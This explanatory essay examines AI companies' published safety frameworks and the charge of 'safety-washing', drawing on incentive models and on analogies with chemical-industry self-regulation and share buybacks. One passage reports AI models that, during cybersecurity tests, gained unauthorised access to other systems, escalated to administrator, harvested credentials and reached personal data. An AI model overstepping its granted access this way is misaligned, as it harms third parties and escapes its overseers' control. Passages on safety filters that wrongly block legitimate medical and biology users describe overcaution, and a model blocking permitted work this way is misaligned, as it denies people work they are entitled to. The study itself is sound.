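# Safety-washing and the reputational uses of AI companies' published safety frameworks

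## What is a safety framework, and what is safety-washing?

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will detect and manage catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The frameworks cover a narrow range of harms, such as those from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or slip out of its developers' control. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, notes that companies give less space to harms such as unlawful surveillance and faked intimate images.

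Safety-washing means gaining a reputation for safety through words or gestures that do not reduce risk enough to justify it. Safety frameworks are easy to accuse of this. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an explainer on a site critical of the industry, complains that each company writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests, grades its own compliance and can rewrite the rules at will. A company can do honest safety work under that arrangement, but it can also publish a document that wins trust and changes nothing, and the two can look much the same from outside.

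### What the documents contain

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies and tracks them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks part by part.

Companies usually begin their safety frameworks with the risks they will watch for. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development by automating AI research. A few companies cover a wider range of risks. NVIDIA lists large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere lists child sexual exploitation.

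For each risk, most companies then set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical risks. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it could carry out the whole process without a human.

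One kind of safeguard protects the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has this file can run the model and remove its training to refuse requests. The other kind controls what ordinary users can get from the model once it is on sale.

| What the company sets out | Frameworks that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people use the model | 12 |
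| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| How the company will update the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full ability | 7 |

METR recorded only whether each policy included an element, so a vague sentence counted as much as a strict one. Even so, four of the twelve companies gave no conditions for halting development, though all twelve described how they would change their policy.

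A safety framework also needs someone with the authority to make decisions. At NVIDIA, models with higher risk scores need higher-level approval. A business unit leader approves models at the fourth of five risk levels, and an independent committee approves those at the fifth. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies from an advocacy group, found that even the fuller recent frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide.

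The public usually learns the results of this testing from a system card (or model card), a report that a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Readers can use it to see what the company did about the framework's general promises for that model.

### From test result to decision

A framework works through if-then commitments, which are promises that the company will take a stated action if a model reaches a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, works through an example about weapons in his primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

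The "if" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" requires the company to offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and to keep the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot do both should not release the model, or even store it.

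Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help someone build a weapon. The decisive experiment would have novices build a real one with the model's help, but nobody can run it, so testers start with cheaper, easier tests, such as written biology questions. If the model does worse than people working without AI, it is unlikely to be much help in building a weapon, and the company can release it with ordinary safeguards.

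If the model answers like an expert, it may only have memorised similar questions, but the cheap test can no longer rule the danger out. The company can then pay for a slower test, in which novices attempt the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless stand-in organism, some with the model and some with only search engines and textbooks. If the group with the model does clearly better, a careful company treats the model as close enough to the threshold to act, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it. A separate team then attacks the safeguards by trying to trick the model into giving the advice. The company delays the release if the team succeeds, and can start selling the model if the team fails and the weights are secure.

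Real cases have partly followed this pattern. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. They added stronger safeguards as a precaution and released the models.

That sequence involves a lot of judgement. Someone at the company usually decides what score counts as expert, how hard the testers should push the model, and when the attacking team has tried enough.

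### How frameworks spread

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy took effect on 19 September 2023. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, which had been advising Anthropic on the idea, described it in general terms in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). According to METR, a good policy has five parts: limits on dangerous capabilities, the protections each limit calls for, tests, a plan for pausing if protections fall behind, and a way for outsiders to check. METR hoped that adopting such a policy would be "a strong and reliable signal" that a developer would notice danger and react to it. Reputation was therefore part of the design from the start, which becomes a problem when a company that would not react can send the same signal.

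METR expected voluntary promises to fall short, and after readers complained, it edited the page to clarify that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It also suggested an exception that has since become important. A developer that considered its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, and had exhausted other remedies, might continue its work in some circumstances if it told its staff, board and the authorities that the work was no longer safe.

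Anthropic built its version around "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models at the time at level 2. Level 3 was for systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. The company acknowledged that the scheme "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if its models outgrew its safety measures. It hoped that rivals would adopt the same standard and start a "race to the top". In the same announcement, it assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude.

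Others moved quickly. Six companies published outlines of their safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. These early texts differed more than their names suggest. OpenAI ruled out releasing any model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, while Google DeepMind would decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each threshold.

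In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, if they had not already done so. According to the UK government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, each framework would explain when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and what the company would do to keep risks below that level. Four more companies signed later. Of the twenty, twelve had published by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, lists six that had not, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. Only ten of the original sixteen had done what they promised, which is a poor result given that the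 first step was only to publish a document.

Lawmakers have since adopted the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for similar risk tiers, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts New York's RAISE Act among the laws that build on company frameworks.

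Safety frameworks keep changing. Anthropic's went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, including a rewrite in February 2026 that dropped its original pledge to pause. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety levels that once organised the whole policy are now the subject of an appendix.

### Where "safety-washing" comes from

The term "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. The standard example is the hotel card that asks guests to reuse their towels to help the planet, which also saves the hotel money on laundry. "Ethics-washing" applied the idea to technology companies that profess ethical principles about AI but do little to act on them. At least one person remembers hearing "safety-washing" among AI ethics researchers as early as 2018.

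The term caught on among people worried about catastrophic risk after *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposed it as a name for a practice Scholl expected to become more common. Scholl reasoned that as work on AI safety attracted money and attention, more people would have reason to present their projects as safer than they were. The post's example was a start-up that planned to train AI to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl conceded that greenwashing often does some real good, and that some hotels with signs asking guests to reuse towels are probably sincere.

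*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) defines safety-washing more fully as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when it is not. For example, a company might choose whichever approach to safety suits it best, or set up a safety team, show it off to journalists and give it little power. Vaintrob's list of harms is more useful than the definition. People may work for a company or invest in it with a false picture of what it does. The public worries less, and a company that already has a reputation for safety has less reason to pay for actual safety work.

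The word also has a second, technical use that has little to do with company policies. In *Safetywashing*, a paper that shares its title with Scholl's post, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether the standard tests of AI safety measure safety at all. They reduced the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability to a single number per model, then checked how closely each safety test correlated with it. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which grades how well a model's answers please people and which researchers use as a measure of "alignment". That was higher than the average correlation among the general-ability tests themselves, which was 67.5%. A company could therefore train a bigger model and announce its higher "safety" score as progress without having done any safety work.

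*Safety Washing*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses the term in a similar way, for tests that systematically overestimate how safe a model is. The two senses can overlap when a company presents scores from such tests as evidence of safety in a system card. But a company can safety-wash in one sense without doing so in the other, and the discussion below concerns the corporate sense.

### Three charges under one name

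Someone who accuses a company of safety-washing may mean that the company is insincere, that it does not follow its policy, or that it follows the policy but the policy does not reduce the danger. Critics often treat these as one accusation, although each needs quite different evidence.

To call a company insincere is to make a claim about its motives. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, the journalist Legum (2026) called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own models. Both criticisms may be fair, but they are about conduct, and a sincere company that thought it pointless to slow down alone would behave the same way as a cynical one. Internal documents or testimony would be better evidence of motive, though a large company may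 not have a single motive.

Whether a company follows its policy is easier to answer, at least in principle. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses, which are still listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin in the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk at most, and the new version of its policy extended the interval between tests to six months. The lapses are breaches, though small ones, and calling them that doesn't require a judgment about Anthropic's sincerity. But the public knows about them because Anthropic chose to disclose them. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of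 whether companies comply, and no standard external audit.

The last charge matters most for safety. A company can meet every deadline in its framework and still release a dangerous model, because its tests missed the danger or its thresholds were too high. AI companies typically don't use explicit numbers for tolerable risk, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. There is also no established way to check a developer's decision about how much risk to accept before it releases a model. A year without a disaster is weak evidence that a framework works, since the frameworks deal with rare disasters that might not have happened anyway.

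The best objection to the idea of safety-washing came from a reader commenting on Vaintrob's 2023 post. The reader argued that we can measure a company's carbon emissions or inspect how it keeps its animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. The reader feared that the word would be used to attack anyone with a different view of the problem, such as a researcher who thinks human extinction far-fetched and works on present-day harms instead. Vaintrob agreed with much of this but doubted that the right answers on climate or humane farming are as settled as the reader implied. Ren and colleagues, who accept the term, also describe AI safety as a poorly defined field.

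The objection is sound, but it does not apply equally to all three charges. It is strongest against the claim that a policy fails to reduce risk, because judging that requires some view of what would. It hardly affects the claim that a company broke its own rules, since anyone can see that a test was three days late without a theory of AI safety. A company that publishes a framework gives its critics a standard that it chose itself, which is more than most greenwashers did. Critics can only use that standard if it is specific, however, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the twelve companies' documents, found commitments so vague that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept them.

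## How can a safety policy help a company without making its AI safer?

A company gets most of the credit for a safety framework on the day it publishes it, when journalists report the launch and customers, job applicants and officials hear about it. The framework becomes expensive months or years later, when a new model nears a capability threshold and the company has to pay for extra tests, hold back a product or stop training.

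Once a company has published a safety policy, outsiders depend largely on its own account of whether it follows the policy. The company can therefore keep its reputation without doing the work it promised, at least until an accident, a leak or an outside review. It may have published the policy in good faith and found only later that keeping the promise would hurt its business far more than breaking it.

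Lawmakers may also give companies credit for their safety policies. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use safety tests and voluntary if-then commitments to steer regulators towards letting the industry govern itself. OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2024 both described the science of testing AI as "nascent". Amodei gave this as a reason not to pass overly prescriptive laws too early, which leaves the companies' own policies to fill the gap. The science was immature, so the argument could be correct as well as convenient for the companies. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless, and a test could protect the public while helping a company avoid a law.

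### Decoupling

Organisation theorists use the term "decoupling" when an organisation's formal policy is separate from what it does. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations often adopt policies because society expects respectable organisations to have them. The policies bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they work. Many of their examples were schools and hospitals, whose results are hard to judge. Strict inspection would expose mismatches between the rules and the daily work, so such organisations inspect lightly and keep their goals vague. A hospital, for instance, may count the patients it treats and avoid counting those it cures. An AI company does something similar if it reports how many tests it ran but says little about how much danger remains.

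Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. People in a decoupled organisation often work hard to make things go well informally, helped by a general assumption of good faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a company responded without central coordination, the gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or unplanned.

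A company can also follow its policy exactly without achieving the policy's goal. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends, and consider it more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. They expect such organisations to grow more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. Anthropic's nine versions of its policy in under three years look a little like constant reform, although a company learning quickly about a new technology would also revise its policy often.

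Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, explains why enforcement can make this worse. The paper is about voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for timber or fair-trade coffee, where outsiders struggle to see what producers do or what effects it has. People who write such standards worry about cheating, so they favour concrete, uniform rules. These are easier to check, but they leave little room for judgement and fit complicated, varied problems badly. If a safety framework required the same biology test every six months, an inspector could easily confirm that the company had run it, even after the test had stopped measuring anything dangerous. The paper is theoretical, and the evidence it reviews on whether sustainability standards work is mixed.

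### The incentives in numbers

A small model with invented numbers shows when a company would keep its promises. The company gains a reputation worth 15 points by publishing a strict framework, and loses 30 points if it keeps the framework's promises. It loses 50 points if outsiders notice a breach. A company that publishes nothing gets 0.

Keeping the promise yields 15 − 30 = −15, whether or not anyone is watching. Breaking it yields, on average, 15 minus 50 times the probability that someone notices. If that probability is 0.2, the company can expect 15 − 10 = 5, so its best choice is to publish the framework and break the promise.

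| Reward for publishing | Chance that a breach is noticed | Stay silent | Publish and keep | Publish and break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.2 | 0 | −15 | **5** |
| 15 | 0.7 | **0** | −15 | −20 |
| 35 | 0.7 | 0 | **5** | 0 |
| 35 | 0.2 | 0 | 5 | **25** |

Watching the company more closely isn't enough to make it keep a safety promise. If the chance of noticing a breach rises to 0.7 and nothing else changes, the company does best to publish nothing. It will publish a promise and keep it only if the reward for publishing and the expected penalty for a breach each exceed the cost of keeping the promise. Here, the expected penalty is high enough only if the chance of noticing a breach is above 0.6. Raising the reward without increasing scrutiny is worse than increasing scrutiny alone, because the company then gains 25 by publishing a promise and breaking it.

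A company can also publish a vague framework. Suppose this brings 8, costs 4 to keep and can't be broken in any way that outsiders could prove. It then yields 4 at any level of scrutiny. If a strict framework brings 15, the vague one is slightly worse for the company than breaking strict promises when few people are watching, but better than silence or strict promises when many are. Closer scrutiny would therefore push this company towards vaguer language. A law that makes companies publish a framework and comply with it, as California's does, rules out silence and raises the penalty for a breach, but companies can still be vague unless the law also sets a minimum for what the framework must contain. The best choice also depends on how much readers value a vague framework. If a strict framework brings 35, keeping its promises yields 5, which is more than the vague one's 4. But if readers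 valued the vague one at 10, it would yield 6.

Once the company has published its policy and been rewarded for it, it only has to compare the cost of keeping the promise with the expected penalty for breaking it. With a 0.2 chance of exposure, keeping the promise has a certain cost of 30, while breaking it has an expected penalty of 10. Even a company that was sincere when it published the policy could face this choice two years later. It could also change the promise before the cost falls due, or let it lapse, as companies have done with emissions targets.

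### What a promise tells outsiders

The model can include differences in how much companies care about safety. Suppose a careful company would do most of the safety work anyway, so that keeping the strict framework costs it only 8. With a reward of 15, it gains 7 by publishing and keeping its word, at any level of scrutiny. When the chance of exposure is 0.2, both companies publish strict frameworks, but only the careful one keeps its promises. Outsiders see two similar documents and can't tell which company is careful. When the chance is 0.7, only the careful company publishes a strict framework. Outsiders can then learn something from the other company's silence, so scrutiny has some benefit even when it stops some companies from publishing.

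*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) examines the ways AI developers try to show good intentions, from ethics principles and press releases to audits. Rosenstock argues that a statement of ethical commitment signals good intent only if it reliably goes together with good behaviour, which depends on how easily a company could make the same statement without behaving well. If a signal takes few resources, a company can send it without changing much, but if it takes many, the company may be unable to compete.

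CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers a pledge credible if whoever makes it will suffer political, reputational or financial harm for backing down. Its work on such "costly signals" began with governments and the risk of accidental escalation between them, but CSET also studied how private companies signal through their decisions about developing and releasing language models. A framework that a company can break without penalty is a weak signal by this standard, however sincere the company is.

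This also hurts honest companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers who want trust need a way to earn it, and that their competitors want to know nobody is cutting corners. If a careful company can't prove it is careful, it gets no more credit than a careless one, and its rivals have less reason to be careful.

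### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies had a similar problem in the 1980s. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public largely blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices in all.

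The codes required certain procedures but let companies set their own targets. A company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled nobody for this when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000.

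King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories had been reporting their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. They took ten years of reports from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join Responsible Care, as were large and well-known ones. After joining, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this method relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that the program had made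 its members worse. They were more confident that it had not made them improve faster than non-members. Members may also have appeared to pollute more at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than they had before, while members improved at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

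They also describe how a shared code can become a "smoke screen". Without one, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. A shared code can hide those differences, because clean and dirty companies can both point to their membership. Membership also gives a company some protection after an accident, because it can argue that it was following accepted practice.

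In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that a modernised management system had replaced the programme's old codes and that a new security programme had third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. Outside measurement seems to have led to improvements that ten years of self-assessment had not.

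American nuclear power companies had better results with self-regulation, according to the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss. The companies' association twice gave its own assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The association had few members, and the companies faced limited competition and a regulator that could punish them, so the comparison can't show which of these factors explains the better results.

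### Announced share buybacks

When a company announces a share buyback, it says it will buy back some of its own shares. Investors tend to like this, because it returns cash to them and suggests managers expect the company to do well. The plan usually gives a number of shares but no date, and the company doesn't have to buy any.

*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed 412 large American companies, which adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990 to buy back their own shares. In an average year, a company with a plan bought 9% of the shares available under it. Companies could keep buying for years, and the study's averages imply that they eventually bought about 43% of the shares available under earlier plans.

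Companies bought fewer shares when the chief executive had more power over the board, which Westphal and Zajac measured partly by how many directors joined after the chief executive. Companies also bought fewer shares when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that hadn't carried out their plans. Westphal and Zajac conclude that executives learn from their contacts that an announcement may be enough. But the effects were small. In the main model, a typical increase in the chief executive's power was associated with companies buying about 0.4 percentage points less of the available shares each year.

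In a separate study, Westphal and Zajac found no evidence that the stock market discounted new plans as the number of unexecuted ones grew. They point out that a sceptical investor may still buy if other investors are likely to welcome the announcement. Their earlier work, *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), examined pay plans meant to align chief executives' interests with shareholders' at more than 400 companies over ten years. Share prices could rise when a company announced a plan it never used, and these symbolic plans made more substantial reforms less likely. An AI safety framework that reassures people could similarly take the place of something stronger, which is a more serious worry than the framework having no effect.

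In a later study, other researchers found that some companies do announce buybacks they never intend to carry out, but that this is rare, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises*. David Ikenberry, a finance professor who worked on the study, called the vast majority of programmes "solid and well intentioned". The two findings are compatible, because a company can announce a plan sincerely and then find a better use for the money. A low rate of buying does not show how often that happened.

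### How well the comparison fits AI

AI companies share several of the conditions that weakened Responsible Care. They promise procedures more readily than results, they mostly judge their own compliance, and the early frameworks carried no formal penalty for a breach. But each company writes its own framework, which makes weak commitments harder to hide. Readers can see that one company sets conditions for halting development and another does not. There are also only about a dozen of these companies, and in a small group one company may value the industry's reputation enough to do more than its share to protect it.

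The biggest difference is that AI risk is harder to measure. Anyone with the records can count the shares a company has bought, and chemical factories had to report their releases before Responsible Care existed. No yearly figure exists for the catastrophic risk from an AI model, so researchers can't repeat King and Lenox's study on safety frameworks. Critics therefore can't show that the frameworks have failed as Responsible Care did, nor can the companies show that they have worked. It is also harder to tell when an AI company has failed to act. A company with a buyback plan can buy shares on any trading day, but a company that has promised to halt development has little to do until a model is dangerous enough to trigger the promise.

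King and Lenox contrast chemical companies with fishermen, who ruin their own livelihoods if they overfish. Pollution hurt the chemical companies mainly through their reputation, so they could protect themselves by improving the public's opinion of them. AI developers are somewhere in between, because a sufficiently bad catastrophe would hurt them too, but most of the victims would be outside the company.

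For the same reason, the buyback study is of limited use for understanding AI companies. Directors who were independent of the chief executive could hold a company to its buyback plan because the promise was to shareholders, whom the directors represent. An AI company makes its safety promises largely for the benefit of the public, so a strong board that answered only to shareholders might well tell the chief executive to release a model even if that broke a safety promise.

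## Do safety frameworks help sell AI to businesses, governments and investors?

The invented company in the model above gained 15 points by publishing a strict framework, but a real company's commercial reward has to come from customers who buy its products, governments that buy them or regulate it lightly, or investors who pay more for its shares. If none of these groups cares about safety frameworks, a company has little to gain commercially from a misleading one. An accusation of safety-washing would then have to rest on what the company gains from other audiences, such as staff and the general public.

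Companies clearly advertise their safety work, but it is hard to show that a framework changed a purchase. Good evidence would be a customer that turned down a better or cheaper model because its maker had a weak framework, or a company that lost sales after weakening its framework. Such cases are hard to find, so the claim that frameworks help sell AI depends mostly on indirect evidence.

### Business customers

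Anthropic (2025) put its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first in its Transparency Hub, a public overview of its safety practices. But the overview reports on the company's voluntary commitments, and Anthropic asked the AI community and policymakers for feedback on it, which suggests that customers weren't the main audience.

Customers are more likely to notice safety when a safeguard interrupts their work. A filter for dangerous biology questions will sometimes stop a doctor or a vaccine researcher. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compared how OpenAI and Anthropic handled this in September 2026. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task. Anthropic promised that its new models would make 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology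 questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

Customers can't tell from those percentages whether the model has become less safe. Suppose the old filter interrupted 100 biology conversations, of which 5 were dangerous. An 85% cut leaves 15 interruptions. If the company built a better filter, those 15 could include all 5 dangerous conversations and only 10 false alarms, down from 95. If it made the old filter less sensitive, the 15 might include only 2 of the dangerous ones. A hospital that pays for the model would see the same drop in interruptions either way. OpenAI's warning is ambiguous too, because a filter that stops honest users may be cautious or just inaccurate.

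Competition pushes AI companies to interrupt users less. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become much more guarded about dangerous questions, while openly available Chinese models would probably tell users whatever they wanted. She asked whether the American companies would "start to rethink some of those guardrails" as a result (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

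A business can try an AI supplier's model on its own work, compare prices, record how often the service fails, and ask for an outside auditor's report on data security. It has no comparable way to check whether the supplier properly tested the model's ability to help people make biological weapons, and it has little reason to try. An insurer that uses a model to summarise claims, for example, would suffer very little of the harm if someone else used the same model to make a pathogen.

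Customers have more at stake when models act on their own. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Even so, any business that lets a similar model into its own systems has a self-interested reason to ask how well the supplier controls it. The business would probably treat this as an ordinary computer security question and ask more about permissions and activity logs than about capability thresholds.

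Much of what business customers say publicly about AI is about money. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". An article about spending is likely to quote people who worry about spending, so this doesn't prove that buyers ignore safety, but it suggests that a reputation for safety has to compete with the savings from cheaper models.

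Anthropic's sales provide a crude test of whether safety commitments attract customers. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause, and if many customers had been buying because of that pledge, some of them should have left. Revenue instead reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the company, considers this poor growth by Anthropic's standards. Mowshowitz's explanations include unpopular models, an impressive rival from OpenAI and problems with data retention, but not the weaker framework. However, demand for AI was growing fast enough to hide the loss of some safety-minded customers, and other customers may never have heard about the change.

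A framework could still help sales indirectly. A purchasing manager who can't judge AI suppliers may take a long safety document as a sign that the company is careful, and assume it is equally careful about data and reliability. This is plausible, and it is how safety-washing would increase sales if it worked on businesses. A survey could test this only if it asked buyers about catastrophic-risk policies separately from data security, since a buyer who says "safety" matters could mean either.

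Customers who care about a supplier's safety framework could write its protections into their contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an opinion piece by a technical expert on an international AI standards committee, advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice when promised protections materially change, a right to have the problem fixed, and a way out of the contract where feasible. If enough customers had such terms, a supplier would risk losing sales whenever it weakened its framework. A customer without them may have no grounds for complaint if the supplier rewrites its framework soon after the sale.

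### Governments

A government can be both an AI company's regulator and its customer. Some governments, such as California's, now ask for frameworks as regulators, whether or not they buy anything. A framework helps a company do business in those places, but having one no longer sets a company apart once the law requires one from every large developer.

In 2026 Anthropic's stance on safety put it in conflict with a very large customer, the US government. The company would not agree to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, also designated the company a "supply-chain risk", meaning a danger to national security.

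*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's court challenge to the designation. In August, a federal district court largely agreed with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case.

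The Pentagon could hold this position and still care about safety. A military customer may dislike depending on a supplier that can veto lawful operations, even if it has no plans to carry them out. It can also argue that elected officials should set such limits. But people who think the law lags behind what AI makes possible would find "any lawful purpose" a weak safeguard.

The two sides were fighting over limits on how a customer could use the model, not over Anthropic's safety framework, since such frameworks mainly concern what a model is able to do. The case is therefore good evidence that a safety stance can lose a company business, but it doesn't show whether any government department has chosen or rejected a model because of its maker's framework.

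Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that other customers might delay or abandon purchases or demand extra contractual protections. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the company also told investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

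A company that cared only about appearances would have had a strong reason to give in to the Pentagon quietly. Anthropic's refusal was costly, so it meets CSET's standard for a credible signal fairly well, although it may also have pleased other customers. But the refusal concerned only surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same month as Trump's announcement, so the refusal was not proof that its whole safety framework would hold.

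### Investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the form an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. On the cover of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company calls its legal structure "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

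Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain to the Associated Press what a public benefit corporation can do. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse such an offer. At an AI company, they could use that freedom to delay releasing a profitable model.

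Anthropic's corporate structure allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't specify how much profit they should give up. Experts told the Associated Press that the company had kept wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. Kreps said the real test would come if the public benefit "becomes costly". Google also appealed to investors' moral values by featuring its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus. The motto was not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

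Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. But a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. To him, the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

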